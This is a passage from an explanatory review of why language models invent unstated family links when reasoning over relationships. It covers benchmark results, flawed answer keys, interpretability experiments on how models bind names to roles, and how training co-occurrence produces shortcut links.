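| Model | Ordinary words, no reasoning | Nonsense words, no reasoning | Gap in points | Ordinary words, 512 tokens | Nonsense words, 512 tokens |
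|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 35.6 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 26.6 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 12.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 5.4 | 96.8 | 95.4 |

A reasoning budget of 512 tokens almost eliminated the gaps for the first three models, which ran on a single graphics card in Pashby's computer. Qwen3.8-Max, which runs on its developer's servers, had little room to improve. At 32 tokens, all four models did worse on the nonsense version than with reasoning off, perhaps because the limit cut them off before they finished.

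In the nonsense version of the pair with Adam, Kevin and Iris, described earlier, the facts are fep(Adam, Kevin) and wug(Iris, Kevin), where "fep" means married and "wug" now means "is a parent of". A model has to look up both definitions, reverse the second link so that Kevin is Iris's child, and combine the two to conclude that Adam is married to Iris's child. Since Adam is male, he is her son-in-law. Three of the four models answered "husband" instead.

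The gap varies widely between relationships. On relationships through marriage, it was about 50 points for Qwen3.8-27B and 32 for Gemma 4 26B. Qwen3.8-Max had trouble mainly with great-aunts and great-uncles. Without the 66 graphs with those relatives, its gap shrinks to 1.4 points, which could easily be chance.

Pashby concludes that the models' ability to combine relationships depends on how the text presents them. That seems right, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. The nonsense version is longer, requires the models to look up definitions and sometimes lists the facts in another order. The models may also have trouble choosing the English word for the answer. In a follow-up on harder graphs, with unconnected families added as a distraction, Pashby showed two models the 15 permitted answers. Gemma 4 31B's gap between the two versions fell from 35.6 points to 4.0. Qwen3.8-27B's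 reversed, from 11.6 points in favour of ordinary words to 9.8 in favour of nonsense words.

A model that answers 97% of ordinary family questions correctly may still invent premises. It may be relying partly on associations between familiar words, which can also lead it to assume links that a text leaves out. The later section on learned associations examines how this happens. The results with a reasoning budget are reassuring, but this test used short chains.

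### A comparison with people

*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026) is one of the few papers that directly compare people and language models on the same questions. Its Personal Relation Task describes six people and identifies each person's friend, enemy, parent or child. In the version closest to the other tests here, the question is something like "Who is Amber's parent's friend?", and the answer is a name. In another version, the answer is a formula, friend(parent(amber)).

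On questions with two relations, the only kind people were given, the five models found the right person about 90% of the time, according to figures in the paper's appendix, compared with 82.8% for people. Individual models ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 96% for GPT-4.1. The models were also better at writing formulas, by about 96% to 71%. Their overall average for finding the person is lower, at 79.8%, because it includes questions with up to five relations.

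The comparison is limited because the 32 participants were paid volunteers working under time pressure, and each answered only eight scored questions. A careful reader with pencil and paper would probably do much better. Still, a person skimming a list of relationships may make at least as many mistakes as a model.

Evelo and colleagues also replaced the names and relations with single letters, a change much like Pashby's. On two-relation questions about who a person is, the models' average fell from 96.5% to 84%, while people's fell only from 84% to 81%. With five relations, the difference between the models became large:

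| Model | Names and ordinary words | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.8 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 93.8 | 77.5 |
| o3-mini | 83.8 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88.8 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.5 | 32.5 |

Picking one of the six people at random would give about 17%, so Qwen2.5-32B was not far above guessing. The DeepSeek model, a version of Qwen2.5-32B with additional training in reasoning, scored three times as high as the original. This agrees with Pashby's finding that reasoning helps most when the words are unfamiliar. All five models are from 2024 or early 2025.

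The Personal Relation Task needs no rules for combining relations, such as that a father's mother is a grandmother, because the solver moves from one person to the next. A model can still fail by following a link that isn't there, misreading the order of the relations or stopping at the wrong person. The drop in the letter version therefore shows that models can lose track of stated links even when they don't have to combine relations.

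### In-laws, gender and the answer key

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models ten facts about an 11-person family and asked how pairs of its members were related. Their "inconsistency" score for this task is the percentage of wrong answers. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 1.96%. DeepSeek-R1 had 9.80%, GPT-4o 13.73% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 68.63%.

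Most of the errors involved in-laws or a person's gender. DeepSeek-R1, for example, concluded that E was both the great-grandfather of Z and the grandmother of X. The first answer puts E a generation too high, and the second treats E as a woman although the text calls E a husband. Lin and colleagues also mention an error from their tests in general, in which a model works out what B is to A when asked what A is to B, then fails to reverse the relationship.

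The answer key has a problem of its own. Drawn as a graph, the ten facts look like this, with lines going down from parent to child:

```
      E --married-- F
      |             |
      C     Y       A       D
       \   /       / \     / \
        \ /       /   \   /   \
         Z       X      B      W
                 |
                 G
```

According to the text, C is E's son and A is F's daughter, but it isn't stated that they have the same parents. C could be E's son from an earlier marriage, in which case he and A might be stepsiblings. Lin and colleagues still treat the ten facts as settling every relationship in the tree. A model can reach their answers only by adding the premise that E's children are also F's, which is the same assumption as "Daniel is Tom's father" in the opening example.

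The assumption affects at least 18 of the 55 pairs, because C, Y and Z connect to A, B, D, G, W and X only through the marriage of E and F. The prompt's list of permitted answers includes neither step-relations nor an option to say that the text does not settle the question. A model that does not make the assumption therefore has no correct way to answer, and the test partly rewards inventing the expected premise.

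Yang and colleagues wrote a similar assumption into the rules of their logic program. One rule reads parent(A, B) :- parent(A, C), spouse(C, B). In their notation, it means that B is A's parent if C is A's parent and B is C's spouse. Applied to the family of the opening example, the program would reason as follows:

1. Elena is Tom's parent and Daniel is Elena's spouse, so Daniel is Tom's parent.
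2. Ruth is Daniel's parent, so Ruth is Tom's grandparent.
3. Ruth is a mother and therefore female, so she is Tom's grandmother.

The program would mark the opening example's answer, "grandmother", as correct, even with the fourth sentence, which rules out Daniel as Tom's biological father, because its rules have no category for step-parents. The same rules do allow for ambiguity elsewhere. For example, a child's uncle can be either the sibling or the sibling-in-law of the child's parent.

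Such rules can be defended when a benchmark's generator never creates stepfamilies, because a mother's husband is then always the father of her children and the rule never gives a wrong answer. With these rules, Yang and colleagues' system agreed with 97% of the labels on the corrected CLUTRR stories without extra facts. But a model given only the story has no information about how the generator works. Stating the convention in the prompt would solve the problem, since the relationship would then follow from the context.

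Other conventions affect scores less obviously. In one of KinshipQA's Crow questions, the model had to list Samantha's "classificatory mothers", meaning women whom the system classes as mothers. It named her mother and her mother's sister. Sun and Kazakov counted this as wrong because they use the term only for women other than the biological mother. Pashby required gendered answers, so "grandchild" counted as a failure where "grandson" was correct. In the nonsense version, 247 of Qwen3.8-27B's 500 answers were not on the list of accepted terms, but Pashby notes that not all of these were failures to combine the relationships. In the nine CLUTRR stories that Mohsenvand's network missed, the benchmark's own rules lead to two different relationships, but the answer key accepts only one.

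### Why a score rarely identifies the error

Even with a perfect answer key, a wrong answer can have several causes. A model that answers "husband" for Adam's relationship to Iris may have overlooked a link, invented a marriage between the two, or combined correct links using a bad rule. Pashby's one-word answers don't show which error occurred.

Some of the other studies produced more text to examine. Evelo and colleagues showed the models a worked example and asked them to answer in the same format, and Lin and colleagues asked for a step-by-step analysis. Both groups scored the final answer. Their papers discuss the kinds of mistakes models make but don't report how often a model used a link that the context didn't contain.

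Sun and Kazakov come closest to such a count. They asked GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 27B to write out their reasoning and sorted the errors by hand. The most common error, at 29.8%, was stopping before the end of the chain. They labeled 48 errors (12.6%) "hallucination" but don't define the term, so it may include invented people or facts as well as invented links. The paper gives the number of responses as 200 in the text and 382 in the table and doesn't explain the difference. At most, the result suggests that invention caused a minority of the errors in two older models whose contexts contained little to distract them.

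Counting only errors introduces another bias. A model that assumes Daniel is Tom's father and answers "grandmother" gets full marks under the rules that Yang and colleagues used, so an error analysis would not include its invented premise. To find such cases, researchers would also have to check each relationship stated in the steps behind correct answers against the text.

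## How a model keeps track of who is related to whom

To find out how a model stores a relationship such as "Alice has daughter Beth", researchers record the numbers it computes while reading the sentence, then alter those numbers to see how its answers change. This requires full access to the model, so the studies below use open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned numbers (parameters), rather than the leading commercial ones.

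### Tokens, layers and attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, so "Alice has daughter Beth" becomes four tokens if each word is a single token. It then gives each token a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. At first, the vector for "Beth" is the same in every text and contains no information about Alice.

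The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates every vector. After some layers, the vector at "Beth" can also carry information from the rest of the sentence, such as that Beth is somebody's daughter. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for each possible next token.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. From each token's vector, the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds to the current token's vector. The key therefore controls when the model retrieves information from a token, and the value is the information it retrieves. In symbols, the share of attention that token t gives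 to token s is

```
weight(t, s) = exp(q_t · k_s / c) / sum of exp(q_t · k_u / c) over all tokens u up to t
```

where q_t is the query at t, k_s is the key at s, and c is a constant. The shares add up to 1. If the text continues "Who is Beth's mother?", a query near the end of the question might match a key at the first "Beth" and retrieve information that leads to "Alice". (Some detectors of invented premises read these attention weights, as the section on checking premises explains.)

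Attention only works backwards, so the vector at "Alice" can't contain anything about Beth, whose name comes later in the sentence. The model has to record the relationship at "Beth" or later. After the model has read the sentence, the sentence can influence the answer only through its keys and values. A researcher who edits these can change the answer without changing the text.

### Binding names to facts

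Binding is the internal process a model uses to tie a name to its role or relationship in the context. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. Without binding, the model would have two people and two countries but no record of who lives where.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), an influential early paper, proposes that a model marks related entities with a shared label, called a binding ID. If a text pairs Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, the model would add one label to the vectors for Alice and France and a different one to the vectors for Bob and Thailand. To answer a question about Alice, it would find the country with the matching label. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model by swapping the labels on the two countries. Accuracy dropped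 from 99–100% to 0–3%, as expected if the model now pairs each person with the other's country. Swapping the labels on both the people and the countries brought accuracy back to 97–99%, and random changes had almost no effect.

One label per pair isn't enough for a family, where the same person can be one character's wife and another's mother. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts that state several facts about each person. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, they found that the vectors form a rough grid, with one direction for the person and another for the type of relationship. One of their texts corresponds to this grid:

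| | Born in | Lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Jose | Austin | Berlin |

They then shifted the model's internal state by one step along the relationship direction. The score for the original answer fell, and the score for the answer in the next column rose. An accidental shift like this could make a model name the wrong relative of the right person, such as a spouse instead of a parent, but the experiment did not test whether such shifts occur by accident.

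### Splicing two families together

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, studied how a model represents connected relationships. They tested 11 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Their 14 settings included family trees, comparisons of age and height, company hierarchies, compass directions, gene networks and equalities between variables. Each context gave two relationships among three people or things, and the model had to answer in one word without writing out its reasoning.

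Models with more than about ten billion parameters reliably inferred unstated relationships in most settings, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. Pashby made a harder change, replacing the words for the relationships.

To examine the internal states, Qin and colleagues ran what they call mosaic experiments. They gave the model two texts with the same structure:

- Control: "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol."
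- Donor: "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona."

They recorded the vectors at every token and layer. In the control recording, they replaced the vectors at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". Then they held the altered recording fixed and asked the model questions about it.

The experiment tests two hypotheses about how the model stores a relationship. In the first, called attribute tagging in the paper, the model stores it as a fact about the daughter. The vectors at "Eve" would then contain something like "has mother Daisy", and the model should answer that Eve's mother is Daisy. In the second, identity–structure binding, the model stores the relationship without names and attaches a name to each role. Eve would then take over Beth's role as Alice's daughter.

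The model answered "Alice". It also answered that Eve's daughter was Carol, although the vectors at the second "Beth", in "Beth has daughter Carol", were still in place. This rules out some simpler explanations too:

| How the model might store the text | Eve's mother | Eve's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| As a fact about each daughter | Daisy | Not given |
| As a sequence of words | Alice | Not given |
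| As a family tree with names attached | Alice | Carol |
| Answers from Gemma 3 27B | Alice | Carol |

The model could still answer the two-hop questions, naming Carol as Alice's granddaughter and Alice as Carol's grandmother. When asked for Alice's daughter, it split its probability between Beth and Eve, as if both names belonged to the same place in the tree. Other models and settings gave similar results, as long as the model could do the task.

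### Adding a name to a role

A single vector has to hold both a name and a role. The simplest possibility is that the model adds the two together, which Qin and colleagues write as

```
a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_sym(s)
```

The vectors at a name token, a(n, s), depend on the name, n, and on s, the person's place in the family tree, which the paper calls a symbol. They are roughly the sum of φ_name(n), a pattern that depends only on the name, and φ_sym(s), a pattern that depends only on the place. For example, if Alice is in the oldest of three generations, the vectors at "Alice" are roughly an "Alice" pattern plus a pattern for that generation.

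If this is right, moving a person from one place to another should change the vectors by the same amount whatever the person's name, because the name cancels out:

```
a(n, s₂) − a(n, s₁) ≈ φ_sym(s₂) − φ_sym(s₁)
```

To measure this difference, Qin and colleagues used one text in which Daisy was the grandmother and another in which she was the granddaughter. They subtracted the "Daisy" vectors in the first text from those in the second to get the change from grandmother to granddaughter. They then added this change to Alice's vectors in the control text and subtracted it from Carol's. The model answered as though Alice and Carol had swapped places.

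This result held in most settings. The main exceptions were spatial settings, such as "The library is east of the museum". This may be because tokens after a name keep a copy of the old information, which then conflicts with the edited vectors. The test is also uninformative for equal variables, because exchanging the two ends of x = y = z changes nothing.

### Storing links in pairs

Qin and colleagues used a control text in which Alice has a daughter, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol. A model could work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter as soon as it reads "Carol", or it could store the two mother–daughter links and combine them only when a question requires it. To find out which, they also used a donor text that changes only the first relationship. In it, Beth is Alice's mother, so Alice and Carol are sisters.

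They replaced the last part of the control recording, from "has daughter" to "Carol", with the donor's vectors for the same words. If the model had already computed how Carol was related to Alice, the transferred vectors should make them sisters. If those vectors contained only the link between Beth and Carol, Carol should still be Alice's granddaughter, and in most cases she was. The models therefore seem to store mainly individual links, much like the edges of a graph, and to combine them when a question requires it.

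Combining links takes extra computation. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) cites a theoretical result that the number of layers a transformer needs to follow k links grows with the logarithm of k. Writing out a chain of thought gives a model more computation, which may be one reason it helps when there are more links to follow.

There were exceptions, most clearly for family trees. When Qin and colleagues swapped the control and donor texts, Gemma 3 27B answered some two-hop questions as though Carol were Alice's granddaughter and others as though she were Alice's sister. Both sets of answers came from the same mixture of vectors. Llama 3.1 70B was also an exception in one case. The models seem to combine relationships sometimes while reading, but it isn't clear when they rely on the result.

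If a model stores links separately, one false link could affect every answer that relies on it and leave the others unchanged. A model that had wrongly stored "Daniel is Tom's father" could then misidentify Tom's grandmother but still answer correctly that Daniel is married to Elena. This is a prediction based on the experiments, which did not test it.

### Implanting a false memory

Qin and colleagues propose that the model answers a question such as "Who is Beth's mother?" in three stages. It finds Beth's place in the tree from her name, follows the link to her mother's place, and retrieves the name attached to that place. The first stage needs keys that contain names so that the model can find the right person, and the last needs values that contain names so that it can retrieve the answer.

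They tested this by removing the names from selected keys and values, replacing each with its average over many texts that had the same relationships but different names. The models still performed well when names remained only in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later layers. The reverse arrangement didn't work. In Gemma 3 27B, keeping the names in about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total for the text, was enough for the model to answer the family questions.

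They then edited some of these values. They took the ones that supply the name for Alice's place and replaced them with the corresponding values for Daisy, who doesn't appear in the control text. The results depended on the direction of the question:

- Asked who Alice's daughter was, the model still answered "Beth". Answering requires the name at the daughter's place, which the edit left alone.
- Asked who Beth's mother was, the model answered "Daisy". Answering requires the name at the mother's place, which the edit had changed.

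No consistent family tree fits both answers. Qin and colleagues call this a unidirectional false memory. When they used yes-or-no questions and edited keys instead of values, the model answered "yes" to both "Is Beth's mother Daisy?" and "Is Daisy's daughter Beth?" Edits in the other settings also changed the answers predictably, with some exceptions, including comparisons of speed and some spatial tasks. Unedited copies of the names elsewhere in the keys and values may explain the exceptions.

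The false-memory results are for one-hop questions. The questions about grandmothers and granddaughters come from the splicing experiments. The edited model would presumably also name Daisy as Carol's grandmother, but the paper does not report this.

The implanted memory also differs from the invented links in earlier sections. It changes the name at one end of a real link, whereas "Daniel is Tom's father" adds a link between two people who are both in the text. Exchanging Alice and Carol is a little closer to inventing a link, since it creates false relationships among the people in the text, but it does so by moving them around an existing tree without adding a link.

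### Three ways to find the right person

The texts in these mosaic experiments have only three people. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, investigated how retrieval changes as a text mentions more of them. They tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". They found three mechanisms:

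- The positional mechanism uses the order of the groups. For example, the answer is in the second group.
- The lexical mechanism uses the name in the question. For example, the answer is in the group that contains Ann.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer word. For example, the answer is wherever "pie" appears.

The reflexive mechanism is useful because attention only works backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name with "tea" attached. Instead, the later word "tea" can store a pointer back to "Tim".

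In ordinary text, the mechanisms all lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues prepared two lists that paired the same people with different food and drink:

| Group | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |

They asked what Ann loves in the second list and recorded the model's state just before it retrieved the answer. They then copied this state into a run where the question was what Tim loves in the first list. In that run, the positional signal ("second group") leads to jam, the lexical signal ("Ann") leads to ale, and the reflexive pointer leads to pie. If the copied state had no effect, the answer would be tea.

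With 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from nearby groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered more there. The positional signal in the middle weakened steadily as the number of groups increased from 3 to 20.

The 20% figure comes from an experiment that deliberately made the signals disagree, so it is not an accuracy rate. When the positional signal agreed with one of the others, Gemma 2 2B consistently gave the answer they indicated. The risk in practice is that the positional signal spreads to neighbouring groups while the signals that would correct it are also weak. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found signs of this when they put filler sentences between the groups. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism in Gemma 2 2B weakened,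 and the positional signal almost disappeared for most groups in the first half of the list.

A model in this state might connect a person to a neighbour's relative, which would look like an invented link. This would not explain why Heyman and Zylberberg's models favoured the last-listed vertices, since the positional signal is sharpest at the end.

These results need not conflict with the mosaic experiments, where exchanging the position signals for Alice and Beth barely changed the answers, because Qin and colleagues exchanged token positions, such as 128th and 131st, while the positional mechanism uses the order of the groups. The three people in their family texts always appeared in the order of the chain, so part of what they describe as Beth's place in the tree could be her position as the second person mentioned.

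### Do unaltered models make these errors?

The interventions show that models use the stored names and links to answer questions, because changing them changes the answers in predictable ways. They also show that if something corrupted this information, a false link could arise and the model could answer in line with it. They don't show that models invent links this way on their own, because the researchers introduced the error in each case.

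Two studies of unprompted mistakes come closer. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 small models (0.4 to 14 billion parameters) a list of eight nouns paired with action words, followed by random tokens, and asked for the action paired with one noun. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's vectors. Across the 14 models with enough errors to measure, the probe found the right action in about 32% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight actions at random. In a related test on eight models, pushing the vectors towards the probe's answer raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. So in some cases the model had stored the right pair but failed to use it.

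Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, found something similar when they put filler text between a stated value and a question about it. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. With stretches of 1,024 filler tokens, the model answered none of 400 questions correctly, but it answered 399 correctly when the researchers repeated the correct pair near the question.

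Both studies suggest that some binding errors happen when the model retrieves a fact, not when it stores it. But their tasks always have a correct pair to find, so a mistake means choosing the wrong partner. In the family example, the text doesn't mention a father for Tom. The model may have stored every link correctly and added one from what it learned about typical families.

Qin and colleagues observed unsupported answers of this second kind. They told the models to answer "Unknown" when the context did not settle the question. The models didn't do this reliably when, for example, they were told that Alice was taller than Beth and Beth was shorter than Carol, then asked whether Alice was taller than Carol. Qin and colleagues mention this as a difficulty in interpreting other results and do not trace how the unsupported answers arose.

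The mosaic experiments also left out written reasoning, which is where Heyman and Zylberberg found their invented edges. Each token in a chain of thought has its own keys and values, and through these a sentence such as "Daniel is Tom's father" can affect later steps. None of these studies included a direct test, which would involve finding runs in which a model writes such a sentence unprompted, checking whether the model's vectors already contained the link, and seeing whether removing the link prevents the sentence.

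## How learned associations replace the links in a text

The text about Ruth, Daniel, Elena and Tom does not establish that Daniel is Tom's father, so a model that outputs this link is presumably drawing on its training. Dai and colleagues give the most detailed account of how training could supply such links. They trained small transformers from scratch on graphs they had designed, so they knew every link in the training data and could watch false links appear during training.

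In their account, next-token prediction is a search over a graph of people, with an edge wherever training has made the step from one name to another likely. The answer should use only the part of the graph that the context picks out. In their John → Kim → Scott example, the model uses an edge outside that part when it outputs John → Scott.

This could happen in two ways. In path reuse, the model learned the link John → Scott in training and uses it even though the context omits it. In path compression, training never included that link, but John and Scott appeared two steps apart so often that the model connects them directly.

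### Path reuse

To study path reuse, Dai and colleagues made a random graph with ten nodes, in which each possible one-way link had a 40% chance of existing. From its 225,808 subgraphs they produced 3,982,697 samples. Each sample lists the links of one subgraph, names a start and a goal, and gives a correct path between them. They scored the model in three ways:

- Exist accuracy is the share of answers in which every link exists in the full graph, whether or not the context lists it.
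- Global accuracy applies the same check to questions with no context, over every pair of nodes that a path connects.
- Local accuracy also requires the answer to obey the context.

An answer that passes the first check but fails the third contains an invented premise, a link that was present in the training data but is not stated in this context.

When the model trained on 20% of the samples, it learned which links exist in general before it learned to use only the ones listed. Local accuracy lagged behind the other two measures, though the model eventually learned to search the subgraphs. With 0.1% of the samples (roughly 4,000), local accuracy stopped improving however long training continued. The model's prediction error kept falling, so a developer tracking only that error would not have noticed the problem.

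This order of learning is unsurprising. A graph like this has about 36 links, which recur throughout the training data, while the list in each context is different. The model can memorise the links quickly and get many answers right without reading the list.

This is hard to apply to a made-up family because Tom and Elena have no links in the training data for a model to reuse. Path reuse could explain "Daniel is Tom's father" only if the learned edges connected kinds of relatives, such as a mother's husband and a father, rather than particular people. That seems plausible, and it fits Pashby's finding that models do worse when nonsense words replace "married" and "parent". But Dai and colleagues tested only links between specific nodes.

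### Path compression

The compression experiments used graphs of 1,000 nodes divided into communities, with links more likely inside a community than between communities. The prompt gave only a start and a goal, so the model had to recall a path from training. An answer counted as correct only if all its links existed.

Accuracy first rose almost to 100% and then declined as the model went over the same paths again and again. With 10 communities it fell only from 1.0 to 0.98, but with 50 it fell from 0.97 to 0.85. In the setting that Dai and colleagues analysed most closely, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.80. (Their text gives this graph 1,000 communities, which would leave each node in a community of its own. Their table of results has 100, with a final accuracy of 0.83.)

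The model's false links most often jumped to a node that was really three steps away, and the share of these errors grew during training. Dai and colleagues attribute this to co-occurrence. Every training path that runs John → Kim → Scott puts Scott shortly after John, and attention lets the model use John's name when it predicts what comes later. The model correctly learns that the two names appear together, but then predicts Scott one step too early.

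A node with many links lies on many paths, so it has more chances to co-occur with other nodes. Dai and colleagues conclude that false links tend to skip nodes with few outgoing links and land on nodes with many. The evidence that they land on nodes with many links is thin. During training, the nodes that the model wrongly jumped to went from 0.06 standard deviations below the average number of outgoing links to 0.025 above it. The change is in the expected direction, but these nodes were close to average throughout.

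### A mix of short and long steps

Dai and colleagues express the idea as a formula for the probability that the model names y after x:

```
P(y | x) = λ₁ T(x, y) + λ₂ T²(x, y) + ... + λ_K T^K(x, y)
```

T(x, y) is the chance of reaching y from x in one random step along the graph, T²(x, y) is the chance of being at y after two steps, and so on. The weights λ₁, λ₂, ... add up to 1. A model with λ₁ = 1 would output only real neighbours.

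The following numbers are invented for illustration. John has links to Kim, Lee, Ann and Bo. Kim, Lee and Ann each have one onward link, to Scott, and Bo has one, to Max. The model weights one-step transitions at 0.7 and two-step transitions at 0.3.

| Name after John | Chance in one step | Chance in two steps | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim (likewise Lee, Ann and Bo) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 |
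| Scott | 0 | 0.75 | 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 |
| Max | 0 | 0.25 | 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 |

Scott is now the most likely next name, although John has no direct link to him. Max is also two steps from John but does not become more likely than Kim, because only one route leads to Max.

In general, a two-step shortcut beats a true neighbour when

```
λ₂ / λ₁ > 1 / (sum of 1/outdeg(m) over all intermediaries m)
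```

where outdeg(m) is the number of links that leave m. In the example the sum is 3, so the ratio of the weights, 0.43, only has to exceed 0.33. The condition assumes that no two-step route leads to the true neighbour.

The graphs in the experiments were much less favourable to shortcuts. With 100 communities and link probabilities of 0.1 inside them and 0.02 between them, a node has about 21 outgoing links. If one intermediary connects two nodes, the model would have to weight two-step transitions about 21 times as heavily as one-step transitions before the shortcut became more likely than a real link. Dai and colleagues did not measure the weights. Their formula also leaves out the goal given in the prompt, which presumably makes nodes near it more likely. So the formula shows how a shortcut can become more likely than a real link, but probably does not explain the error rates they observed.

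### Stories and fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues also looked for compression in ordinary prose. They built a graph of 500 people with 40 types of relationship and had a Gemini model turn paths through it into 80-word stories. In one, Kimberly King works with Marlene Beck, who is a friend of Scott Cox, whose supervisor is Gary Murphy. The researchers trained new transformers of 6 to 24 layers on the stories, prompted them with a person's name, and compared the names in each story the models wrote with the path in the graph.

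The models preserved the most of each path early in training. They skipped more people after the prediction error levelled off, even with extra layers. A four-layer model trained on DocRED, a collection of real documents with a hand-made graph of the facts in them, showed the same pattern. This is a looser test than the one on bare paths, because a story can leave out Marlene without stating that Kimberly knows Scott.

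Further training can restore some of the lost accuracy. Dai and colleagues took a model at three stages of its original training, when its accuracy was 0.85, 0.75 and 0.68, and fine-tuned it on a fifth of the paths. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates correct paths, raised accuracy by up to about 0.2, but the results were unstable and the most compressed model sometimes got worse. Reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm raised accuracy more consistently, by up to about 0.3.

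The reward in the PPO runs depended on whether the links in the answer existed, which a program can check only if it has the complete graph. Therefore, the result may not apply to reasoning models whose reward depends only on the final answer.

### Shortcuts in larger models

Three differences make it uncertain how far these results apply to the models people use. The transformers were tiny. In the compression experiments, they trained on the same paths up to 49 times, whereas developers of large models usually repeat most texts far less (although famous facts recur in many different texts). Compression also appeared when models recalled a path with no context, whereas a model that invents a premise departs from the context it was given.

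There is good evidence that larger models learn direct links between the ends of a chain. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, studied GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B, which have six and seven billion parameters. One of their example questions is which continent will host the next Olympic Games. A model could work out that the host is Japan and that Japan is in Asia, or it could have learned to associate the Games with Asia. Both routes give the same answer, but if someone edits the model so that the host is France, a model that relies on the association still answers "Asia" instead of "Europe".

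Ju and colleagues tested 3,000 chains with three editing methods and traced at least one wrong answer to such a shortcut in 15% to 24% of cases. In these cases, the first and last items usually occurred together more often in Wikipedia, as the co-occurrence explanation predicts. Ju and colleagues also report that models use fewer shortcuts when they write out a chain of thought, but their evidence is a small difference in the overlap between the internal units active for a multi-hop question and those active for its single hops. For pairs that frequently occur together, the overlap was about 3.5% with a chain of thought and 2.9% without.

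A model can use a learned shortcut alongside the longer route. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found a two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct association between Dallas and Austin. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a single example can't show how often the direct route determines the answer.

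Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, come closer to the family example because some of their questions have no true answer. They asked Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters for facts such as the calling code of the country where a celebrity was born. In the middle layers, the models represented several candidate countries at once, and the strength of each candidate predicted the strength of the matching final answer. The same relationship held when the people were fictitious. The models apparently filled in the missing first fact with guesses and then processed those guesses in the normal way. The study found a correlation and did not test whether the candidates caused the answers.

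### When the text contradicts a learned fact

Path reuse predicts that a model will sometimes keep a learned link when the context says otherwise. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested this with 450 questions on matters such as who directed a film. Each came with a sentence asserting a different answer. In one condition the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, it had already answered the question from memory in an earlier turn. The table gives the percentage of cases in which models adopted the answer in the sentence, for the least and most famous thirds of the subjects:

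| Model | Obscure, sentence only | Famous, sentence only | Obscure, after answering | Famous, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

The first two columns are the best evidence against path reuse as a general explanation. When the text had one contradicting sentence and there was no earlier answer, four of the five models almost always followed the text, even on famous subjects. Telling the models to use only the document brought all five close to 100%. Evidently, not every large model shares the small transformers' weakness at following a context.

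The last two columns show that once a model had stated its learned answer, it kept to that answer more often when the subject was more famous. A chain of thought also contains the model's earlier statements, and the section on why later steps agree with the invented link discusses their effect.

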